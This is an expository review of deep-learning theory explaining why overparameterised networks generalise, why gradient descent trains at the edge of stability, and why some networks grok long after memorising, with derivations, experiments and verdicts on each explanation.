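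Nam (2024), in *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, gives a formula that makes the division concrete. If independent feature $k$ has variance $\rho_k$, the fit recovers on average a fraction $L_k$ of its true coefficient, where

$$L_k=\frac{\rho_k}{\rho_k+\kappa},\qquad \sum_k L_k=n.$$

The second equation fixes $\kappa$ by requiring the fractions recovered across all features to sum to $n$, the number of examples. With 100 examples, five features of variance 1 and 1,995 features of variance 0.001, the fit recovers about 98 per cent of the coefficient on each high-variance feature and 5 per cent on each low-variance one.

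Nam illustrates this by fitting a model made of 2,000 sine waves to 100 noisy points, with most of the strength given to the five slowest waves. When the true function is the slowest wave, the fit follows it closely except for narrow spikes that reach the noisy training points. When it is the tenth wave, the same model fits the wrong curve with its strong waves and makes up the difference with spikes, so it still fits the training data perfectly but predicts badly.

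Deep networks seem to fall somewhere in between. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the proportion randomised. Part of that increase comes from having fewer correct labels, but the noise probably also did some harm.

### Did older theory already cover this?

Wilson argues that good generalisation requires a model flexible enough to fit anything and a soft preference for simple solutions, which favours them without ruling out complex ones. Wilson's example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data with mostly low-order terms but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that assigns probabilities directly to functions, reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

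The formal version is a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every hypothesis $h$ in a countable set:

$$\text{test error}(h)\le\text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Here test error means the expected error on new data, and $P(h)$ is the weight assigned to hypothesis $h$ before seeing the training data. These weights can be chosen to favour hypotheses with shorter descriptions, so that a trained network that compresses to $C$ bits has $\log\frac{1}{P(h)}$ of at most $C\log 2+2\log C$. This limit depends on the network's compressed size rather than its number of parameters.

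This measure separates true labels from random ones. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them cannot have a much shorter description. The square-root term is then above 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. A network trained on true labels can be far more compressible, but to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to compress to about 1,400 bits. The Inception network's parameters take up about 53 million bits at standard precision. A related family of bounds, called PAC-Bayes, needs fewer bits because it considers a range of good solutions instead of one. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters.

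Wilson also doubts that gradient descent's own bias matters much. Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until some gave a low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Wilson argues that this happens because parameter settings that fit the training data and generalise take up far more volume of parameter space than those that fit it but don't generalise, especially in large networks. The experiment is good evidence that gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation, but weaker evidence about large networks, because random guessing can only find a fit on small problems.

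Simon and colleagues accept that networks are biased towards simple functions, but they object that nobody has specified this bias. Researchers have characterised it precisely only in special settings, such as those above. For networks in general, they do not yet know whether training minimises any single measure of complexity. Candidates include the norm of the weights, the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Simon and colleagues expect the answer to depend on the details of training and on the structure of natural data.

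The two positions are compatible. Wilson shows that generalisation by very flexible models doesn't contradict statistical theory, but concedes that how scale strengthens the preference for simplicity is still poorly understood. The bounds are also computed from the trained network, so they can certify that training found a compressible solution, but they don't explain why it did or which architecture would lead to a better one.

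### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis offers another possible reason why extra parameters help. Frankle and Carbin trained a dense network, pruned away many of its weights, and reset the remaining ones to their original starting values. When they retrained this smaller network, it matched the full network's accuracy in no more steps than the full network had taken. Jeffares and van der Schaar judge that later experiments and theory strongly support the existence of such subnetworks, although the procedure for finding them is sensitive to training settings.

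The lottery ticket result shows that a good solution can need far fewer weights than the network contains, which fits the evidence on compressibility. The experiment doesn't establish that large networks train well because they hold more tickets and so are more likely to include a winner. The choice of which weights to keep comes from a fully trained network, so it already contains information about the data. The ticket also generalises about as well as the full network, and why either does so remains unexplained.

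### Verdict

The explanation for how networks can generalise despite being able to memorise their data is settled in outline. It can be derived from the bounds and the linear models. Shuffling the labels tests it cleanly, because this destroys the regularities linking inputs to labels without changing the network's capacity, and generalisation disappears. The explanation also extends to models in use, since Wilson cites informative bounds for language models with billions of parameters. Many language models have too few parameters to count as overparameterised, so the original puzzle is less acute for them.

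Researchers disagree about what determines how well a given network will generalise. Norm, margin and compressed size each have some support, but none reliably predicts a network's test error before training. The theory of linearised networks does produce such predictions, but it leaves out feature learning. Engineers still measure generalisation by testing networks on held-out data.

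## Why gradient descent trains at the edge of stability

Most results on implicit bias assume that gradient descent takes very small steps and follows a smooth path downhill. Engineers use much larger steps, often so large that classical theory predicts divergence. Networks train anyway, and researchers now have a good quantitative explanation of why, at least when every step uses the whole training set.

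### The classical limit on step size

At any setting of the weights, the loss curves more in some directions than in others. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The sharpness $S$ is the largest eigenvalue.

On a bowl-shaped loss $\tfrac12 Sx^2$ the gradient is $Sx$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

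$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta Sx_t=(1-\eta S)\,x_t.$$

In a quadratic bowl with sharpness $S$, each gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1-\eta S$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $S<2/\eta$. For $\eta=0.01$ the limit is 200. At a sharpness of 190 the factor is $-0.9$, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it, and 50 steps reduce the error to about half a per cent of its starting value. At 210 the factor is $-1.1$, and 50 steps multiply the error by 117. With many weights, the loss along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate bowl, so one direction above the limit is enough to make training diverge.

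### What happens in networks

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then bounced back and forth along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic bowl, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long periods, although it often rose from one step to the next. Researchers call the initial climb progressive sharpening and the regime that follows it the edge of stability.

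The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks trained on those 5,000 images, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in standard ResNet and VGG classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. With cross-entropy loss, however, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training because the loss flattens as the margins grow.

Smaller steps would avoid the instability but make training much slower. In a VGG network trained with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. To stay below the limit throughout, the step size would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16.

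Two further experiments link the plateau to the stability limit. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 midway through a run, the sharpness immediately rose again and levelled off near the new limit. They also added momentum, which carries over a fraction $m$ of the previous step. For the most common form of momentum, the bowl calculation gives a limit of $(2+2m)/\eta$, and the sharpness levelled off there.

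### How the oscillation limits itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training doesn't diverge. In a simplified picture, the loss is a valley whose walls get steeper further along. If $v$ is the position along the valley and $x$ the distance from its floor, the walls add $\tfrac12 S(v)x^2$ to the loss, where $S(v)$ is the curvature across the valley at $v$. The slope of this term along the valley is $\tfrac12 x^2S'(v)$, so a step from either wall also moves the weights towards the part of the valley with gentler walls. The movements across the valley alternate in direction and nearly cancel, but the movements along it add up because $x^2$ is never negative.

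A quadratic approximation misses this effect because it treats the curvature as constant. The effect first appears in the third-order term of the loss, which adds $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$ to the gradient. Let $x_t$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $y_t$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form, training then follows

$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right).$$

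Here $\alpha=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $\beta=\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$ sets how strongly the oscillation lowers it. While the oscillation is small, the sharpness rises. Once the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows, and when $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the sharpness starts to fall. When the sharpness drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle can begin again.

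Suppose $\eta=0.01$, ordinary descent raises the sharpness by 1 per step, and the oscillation starts at 1 per cent of its equilibrium size. Under the equations, the sharpness rises from 200 to about 231 in 33 steps, then falls to about 148 by step 44. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles settled towards equilibrium after a few rounds.

They also proved that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. This explains why the loss falls over the long run, since the constraint blocks movement in only a couple of directions. The proof assumes progressive sharpening, a single unstable direction and limits on the higher derivatives. The predictions matched the measured loss and sharpness for a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer.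 Some runs, especially with logistic loss, violated the assumption on higher derivatives, and predicting them required a more general version of the equations.

An earlier experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues, which used small random batches, supports the causal claim. When they removed all movement along the sharpest direction, the sharpness rose further than usual.

### Central flows

Often several eigenvalues reach $2/\eta$, and the oscillations then interact, sometimes chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid following each bounce by modelling the average path. Over a few steps $x$ averages to zero, but $x^2$ averages to some positive value $\sigma^2$. With one unstable direction, the averaged weights follow

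$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\nabla S(w)\right],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}.$$

In this equation, called the central flow, $\sigma^2$ takes the only value that holds the sharpness exactly at $2/\eta$. This value is also the equilibrium value of $x^2$ in the earlier equations. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$. When every Hessian eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$, the extra term vanishes and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent with very small steps.

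The flow also predicts the average training loss, which is the loss on the valley floor plus $\sigma^2/\eta$ from the bouncing. The loss on the floor never increases, even while the measured loss is spiking. The step size therefore sets both the speed of movement and the maximum sharpness.

Experiments tested the theory by running each optimiser and its central flow from the same starting weights. They covered six architectures, including a ResNet, a vision transformer and the sequence model Mamba, trained on part of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task. The two paths generally stayed close in weight space, while the small-step path drifted away from the optimiser's. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillation in each unstable direction.

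The paper covers gradient descent, RMSProp (which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients) and a simpler version of RMSProp with one scale for all weights. When run without its curvature term, the RMSProp flow moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly, so the oscillations indirectly speed up training.

The approximation gets worse at large step sizes, after large spikes and in networks with ReLU activations, and it is often less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. The derivation is informal, and it imposes the plateau at $2/\eta$ instead of deriving it. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) derives the plateau from three equations for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The size grows when the sharpness is above $2/\eta$ and shrinks when it is below, so the equations produce both the plateau and the overshoot when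 the sharpness first reaches the limit.

The original central flows also left out momentum, and therefore Adam, which combines momentum with RMSProp's scaling. In November 2026, Regis and Chewi derived flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. Their flows tracked the optimisers on representative architectures, again with full batches. The exact level of the plateau is less certain for some optimisers. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports systematic departures from the predicted limits when training a fully connected network with several of them, though a recalibrated formula removes most of the difference.

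### Why the sharpness rises at all

All of these models assume progressive sharpening. The two-layer example from the previous section, in which the product $u=ab$ grows towards its target $s$, shows one way it can happen. With the loss $\tfrac12(s-u)^2$, the sharpness is $u+|2u-s|$. It starts near $s$, dips to $s/2$ when the pattern is half learned, and ends at $2s$. It rises because the loss is more sensitive to each weight when the other is larger. But it only doubles overall, whereas the VGG network's sharpness rose about 350-fold.

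Simon and colleagues note that proofs exist for deep linear networks, and *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) adds one for a very small nonlinear model. In realistic networks, the evidence is mostly descriptive. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) finds that sharpness rises more with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches. Nobody can yet use the architecture and the data to calculate how far sharpness will rise.

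### Small random batches

With small batches, the full-batch sharpness settles below $2/\eta$, if it settles at all, and smaller batches give lower values. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that a different quantity, which they call Batch Sharpness, hovered around $2/\eta$ across a range of step sizes, batch sizes and architectures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged with more weight on batches with large gradients. When they raised the step size or cut the batch size after Batch Sharpness had reached about $2/\eta$, training became unstable and the loss spiked. The same changes made earlier did not have this effect.

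Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended self-stabilisation to explain the lower full-batch sharpness. At equilibrium $x^2$ must still average $2\alpha/\beta$, but batch noise now adds to the oscillation at every step. The oscillation can stay level only if the curvature damps it slightly, which requires a sharpness below $2/\eta$. If the gradient noise along the sharpest direction has variance $\nu$, the gap is

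$$\Delta S\approx\frac{\eta\beta\nu}{4\alpha}.$$

Halving the batch size roughly doubles $\nu$, and so doubles the gap if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10. The theory is a substantial advance, but it still assumes one unstable direction, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\nu$ all depend on the current point in training. It predicts the average sharpness but not the long-run path of training, which a central flow gives for full batches.

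### Does low sharpness improve generalisation?

Larger steps might also help networks generalise if they keep training in flatter regions. Several studies cited in *Product-Stability* (2026) found that flatter solutions tend to have lower test error, and that sharpness-aware minimisation, which penalises sharpness, can improve generalisation. Damian and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent generalised better with larger steps in a standard setting.

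These results don't show that low sharpness is the cause, because changing the step size or the training method also changes the path through weight space. Sharpness also depends on how the weights represent a function. In the two-layer example with a target of 1, the weights $a=b=1$ give a sharpness of 2, while $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ give about 100, even though both settings compute the same function and so have the same test loss. Low sharpness may still correlate with good generalisation among the solutions that training usually reaches. Central flows cannot settle this, because they describe the curvature penalty but not which features it favours.

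### Verdict

The explanation of the sharpness plateau largely meets the derivation criterion, but it has an important gap because it assumes progressive sharpening. It also passes the intervention test, because changing the step size moves the plateau as predicted and blocking the oscillation lets the sharpness rise further.

The strongest prediction is the curvature limit, which follows from the step size and momentum alone. The central flow predicts much more, but calculating it requires measuring the loss's curvature repeatedly, takes more compute than ordinary training, and is feasible only for small networks.

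The test of use gives a mixed result. The central flow paper by Cohen and colleagues notes that researchers have seen edge-of-stability behaviour on larger tasks such as ImageNet and machine translation, but the most accurate theory covers full-batch training, which engineers almost never use. The explanation for why sharpness stops rising near $2/\eta$ is therefore settled for full-batch gradient descent and partly settled for small batches. The cause of progressive sharpening in realistic networks is still unknown, and researchers disagree about the link between sharpness and generalisation.

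## Why some networks generalise long after memorising

In grokking, a network generalises only long after it has fitted its training data, whereas most networks that generalise begin to do so while they are still fitting it. *From Approximation to Emergence* reserves the word for large delays and warns against using it for every late improvement in a test curve.

### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill the gaps in arithmetic tables. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round after 96, as hours do on a clock, and the complete table for division has 9,312 equations. The researchers used a random half of these as training data. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

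The network took about a thousand times as many steps to learn the other half of the table as it took to fit the half it was trained on. Test accuracy barely changed for the first 100,000 steps, and test loss rose for most of that time, which is normally a reason to stop training. Power and colleagues had deliberately lengthened the delay by leaving out weight decay, and trained for ten times their usual number of steps.

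Less data makes the delay longer. When a network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of a table for combining permutations of five objects, each percentage point less training data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. The time therefore grew five- to eightfold as the share fell from 30 to 25 per cent. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes to training. On some tables, such as the one for $x^3+xy^2+y$, the network could memorise 95 per cent of the equations and still not predict the rest within the training budget.

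### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network computes in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. It generalised after about 10,000 passes over the training pairs, long after fitting them.

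The trained network treats addition as rotation:

1. It turns the number $a$ into the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and the whole number $k$ is a frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of this angle, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the layer after them multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They rely on identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$.
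3. The output layer rotates back by the angle of each candidate answer $c$ and adds up the results over several frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. For $3+4$ modulo 5 with $k=1$, the right answer is 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The candidate $c=2$ scores $\cos 2\pi=1$. The candidates 1 and 3, one step away on the circle, score about 0.31, and 0 and 4, two steps away, score about $-0.81$.

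With 113 numbers on the circle, the steps are much smaller. A single frequency still ranks the right answer first, but the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998. A confident answer requires a wide lead, and to get a lead of 10 from one frequency the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 6,500. Using several frequencies solves the problem, because numbers that are close together at one frequency can be far apart at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, scores 2.59, so multiplying each cosine by about 4 is enough for a lead of 10.

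Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores, and when they replaced the real scores with that sum, the test loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines to the output layer, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

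The account also predicts that each frequency needs two directions, one for its cosine and one for its sine. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 97 and found that the layer encoding the numbers used about four frequencies, which implies about eight directions. On average, 7.7 directions were enough to keep 99 per cent of the test accuracy.

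Other networks may work differently. In the same study, a two-layer network without attention spread its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies. For operations other than modular addition, researchers disagree about which algorithm grokked networks learn.

### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the trained network used, they looked for them earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while test accuracy stays flat. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. The excluded loss is the training loss when those five are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. They used these measures, along with the size of the weights, to divide the training run into three phases.

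- **Memorisation**, up to epoch 1,400. The training loss falls, and the five frequencies play no part.
- **Circuit formation**, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The restricted loss starts to fall and the excluded loss rises, while training and test loss stay flat. The network is gradually replacing its memorised answers with the rotation algorithm.
- **Cleanup**, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The weights shrink sharply as weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly drops.

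So the general circuit exists well before test accuracy jumps. Accuracy probably stays low until then because the memorising parts of the network still add large wrong scores on unseen pairs.

These measures are seriously limited as a warning system because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. Mehendale and Chopra tried measuring how closely the network's internal weights follow a single wave, which doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance. This measure rose before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never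 did.

### Why generalisation comes late

The three phases do not explain why the general circuit forms so slowly, or why the network switches to it when its training loss is already close to zero.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses weight decay to explain the shift from memorising to generalising. Even after a network has fitted its data, larger weights lower the loss further by scaling up its output scores (logits), but weight decay penalises large weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, and training with weight decay gradually favours the more efficient circuit. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general circuit can handle new examples without larger weights. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above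 which the general circuit is more efficient.

This led to the untested prediction that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it then trains on a dataset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues observed this effect, which they call ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the reduced dataset shrank past a threshold, and the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. They also looked for networks that generalise only partly, with the two circuits evenly matched. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy.

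Varma and colleagues say their account is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in the most famous run by Power and colleagues. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent may have a similar effect. They also leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to starting weights that are too large. In their picture, many solutions with large weights fit the training data, but those that generalise lie in a zone of moderate weight size. A network that starts outside the zone quickly finds a nearby solution that only memorises, and then drifts inwards as weight decay shrinks the weights. If the weights start at size $w_0$ and the zone lies at $w_c$, the drift takes a time of about

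$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay alone halves the weights in about 700 steps, and at a tenth of the strength it would take about 7,000. In a small network trained to imitate another, the delay did scale as $1/\gamma$, while the time to fit the training set did not depend on $\gamma$. Liu and colleagues also nearly eliminated grokking on arithmetic by holding the weights at a small fixed size.

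But a network can grok while its weights are growing. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, showed this for a two-layer network learning modular addition by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. Their explanation rests on how much a network's internal features change. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network stays close to its straight-line approximation,

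$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

and fits the data by recombining the features it started with. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. Grokking occurs when a network first fits its data lazily, with features that are poor for the task, and only later learns better ones.

Kumar and colleagues analysed this in a network that learns a quadratic function of $D$ inputs. With fixed features, known as lazy training, the network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, but if it can learn features it may need only about $D$. For $D=100$, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. When the number of examples is between these amounts, lazy training can fit the data without generalising, and feature learning can later make the network generalise.

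The theory predicts that making training less lazy will shorten the delay. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because the network can then fit the data with only tiny changes to its weights. When Kumar and colleagues reduced this constant without changing the size of the starting weights, the delay gradually disappeared, both for handwritten digits and for the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Large starting weights also make training lazier, so the theory explains the results in *Omnigrok*. However, it gives no formula for the length of the delay.

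*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to rounding in the softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about $10^{-7}$ to 1 leaves exactly 1, so a wrong answer's term can vanish from the sum when the right answer's logit leads by about 17. If all the wrong answers' terms vanish, the computed loss is exactly zero and the right answer's logit no longer contributes to the gradient. Training then stalls, and the network may never generalise.

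Networks reach this point because, after fitting the data, they lower the loss mainly by scaling up all their logits, which changes none of their answers. Prieto and colleagues argue that this scaling also causes the delay, since it uses up steps that could have improved the solution. In their experiments, replacing the exponential with a slower-growing function produced grokking without weight decay, in settings where the standard softmax had left test accuracy at chance. In a separate test, they eliminated the delay by removing the part of each step that points along the current weights, which scales the logits. With this change, one transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 steps.

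### How the explanations fit together

Most of these accounts are compatible because they address different questions. Circuit efficiency concerns which solution a network ends up with, lazy training concerns why the general solution comes late, and softmax failure concerns why some networks never reach it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines several of these ideas mathematically. It describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution, then a slow phase, which weight decay triggers or speeds up, in which the network drifts among solutions that fit the data.

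The accounts conflict when each is taken to explain every case. Experiments by Kumar and by Prieto show that the weights need not shrink. Runaway logits cannot explain delays under squared error, where overshooting the target raises the loss. Lazy training cannot explain every case either, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, whose features never change.

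Delayed generalisation can occur even in linear regression. When there are more coefficients than training examples, the data leave some directions in weight space unconstrained, and only weight decay acts along them. If it shrinks the weights in those directions by 0.01 per cent at each step, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps, long after the model may have fitted its data. If those weights start large, they keep the test error high until they shrink. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that ridge regression can go through all the stages of grokking, and they bound the delay in terms of the training settings.

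Weight decay affects the time to generalise much more in some settings than in others. In Mehendale and Chopra's two-layer network trained on squared error, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 left that time at about 13,000 steps. With cross-entropy loss, stronger weight decay cut it from 10,100 steps to 2,300. This would be expected if weight decay mainly keeps the logits from growing unchecked in such networks. In the *Omnigrok* experiments, it instead shrinks starting weights that are too large.

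It therefore seems likely that several mechanisms can produce the same curve. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes this point with a solvable model, in which fitting the data, learning the useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) is one of the latest papers to propose a new mechanism.

### Does falling rank cause grokking?

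As networks grok, their weight matrices usually come to rely on fewer directions. Researchers measure this with the effective rank, which counts the directions a matrix uses, with weaker ones counting for less. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that weight decay pushes the network towards generalisation by lowering this rank.

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether the fall in rank comes before generalisation. All 29 of their main transformers that grokked memorised their data within 250 steps, but they reached 95 per cent test accuracy between step 6,500 and step 21,000. Rank in the matrix they followed most closely fell fastest about 900 steps after the 95 per cent mark, however late a network reached it. But the fall began about 1,900 steps before that mark, when test accuracy averaged 34 per cent, so the order is less clear-cut than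 the timing of the fastest fall suggests. Even so, in almost every run accuracy started to rise before rank started to fall. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) likewise finds that the rank of the embedding, the matrix that encodes the input numbers, reaches its lowest point well after grokking begins.

Timing alone cannot establish cause, so Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank from the start of training by writing a matrix as a product of two thinner ones. Factorising a matrix changes how the network trains even when it doesn't limit the rank, so they compared each limited network with a version factorised at full rank. The table gives the results for five runs per setting, including the average time to reach 95 per cent test accuracy among the runs that reached it.

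| Highest rank allowed | Input matrix: runs that grokked | Input matrix: average step | Embedding: runs that grokked | Embedding: average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no limit) | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

The final solution needs only about 13 directions in the input matrix (the first matrix after attention) and 8 in the embedding, so most of these limits allowed it, but they didn't reliably help. The few lower averages exclude the runs that failed, and results varied widely between runs. In the two-layer network, a mild penalty on rank delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200.

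This is good evidence that low rank is not the cause of grokking in these networks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of gentler pressure towards low rank in other architectures, where *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) proposes penalising rank to speed up grokking.

### Does grokking happen in language models?

The theories imply that ordinary pretraining should rarely produce grokking. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because training loss and test loss are then the same. Language-model pretraining comes fairly close to that limit because it makes few passes over the text. Varma and colleagues add that a sharp transition needs one fast memorising solution and one slow general one, with nothing in between. Language instead draws on many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency.

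Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they took ten checkpoints from pretraining, briefly fine-tuned each one, and tested it on benchmark questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Benchmark scores improved steadily only after the model had memorised enough text, and the lag was longer for mathematics and code. They found no single transition across the whole dataset, but reported "local" grokking in matched groups of training texts and test questions.

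The evidence for local grokking is weak. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so accuracy within a group has to jump at that checkpoint whatever the model is learning. A model can also have low loss on a text without having memorised it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can settle before the model has seen the text, which earlier work might have counted as generalisation. Answering a benchmark question is also a different and often harder task than predicting the next token, so a lag between the two doesn't necessarily mean that the model memorised first. Their finding about routing may still be useful. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the routes for different texts became more alike as benchmark scores improved.

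*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) makes a more modest claim about models with 35 to 130 million parameters. For five grammatical patterns, it splits test cases by the model's exposure to related text. Accuracy rose first on the cases that stand in for training data, and later on those that stand in for held-back data. This is closer to the original comparison, but the split is only a proxy, and the paper calls the result an analogue.

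The evidence from image networks is also limited. Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights to produce grokking on handwritten digits. Other researchers reported that ordinary image classifiers become robust to deliberately misleading images long after they have learned to classify normal ones. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) rejects the comparison with grokking, and notes that the softmax failure described above can occur when networks train for too long. *Position* treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that engineers can avoid it by adjusting training settings. If grokking does matter in practice, it is most likely to matter when networks train on a small dataset many times over. Language models also acquire some abilities abruptly, but an abrupt gain counts as grokking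 only if the model had already fitted the relevant training data.

### Verdict

The algorithm for modular addition is settled for the small transformers in which Nanda and colleagues found it. The trigonometry shows why it works, removing its parts has the expected effects, and it correctly predicts how many directions a network needs. The test of use hardly applies, because adding modulo 113 is not a practical reason to train a transformer. Researchers still disagree about how widely similar algorithms occur in other networks and for other operations.

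The delay is partly explained. Researchers can derive it in simple models, and they can lengthen, remove or reverse it by changing the output scale, the starting weights, the optimiser or the amount of data. Ungrokking is an unusually good example of an effect predicted before it was observed. But no single explanation covers all known cases, and nobody can reliably calculate how long a new network will take to generalise. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still describes the length of the delay as unresolved.

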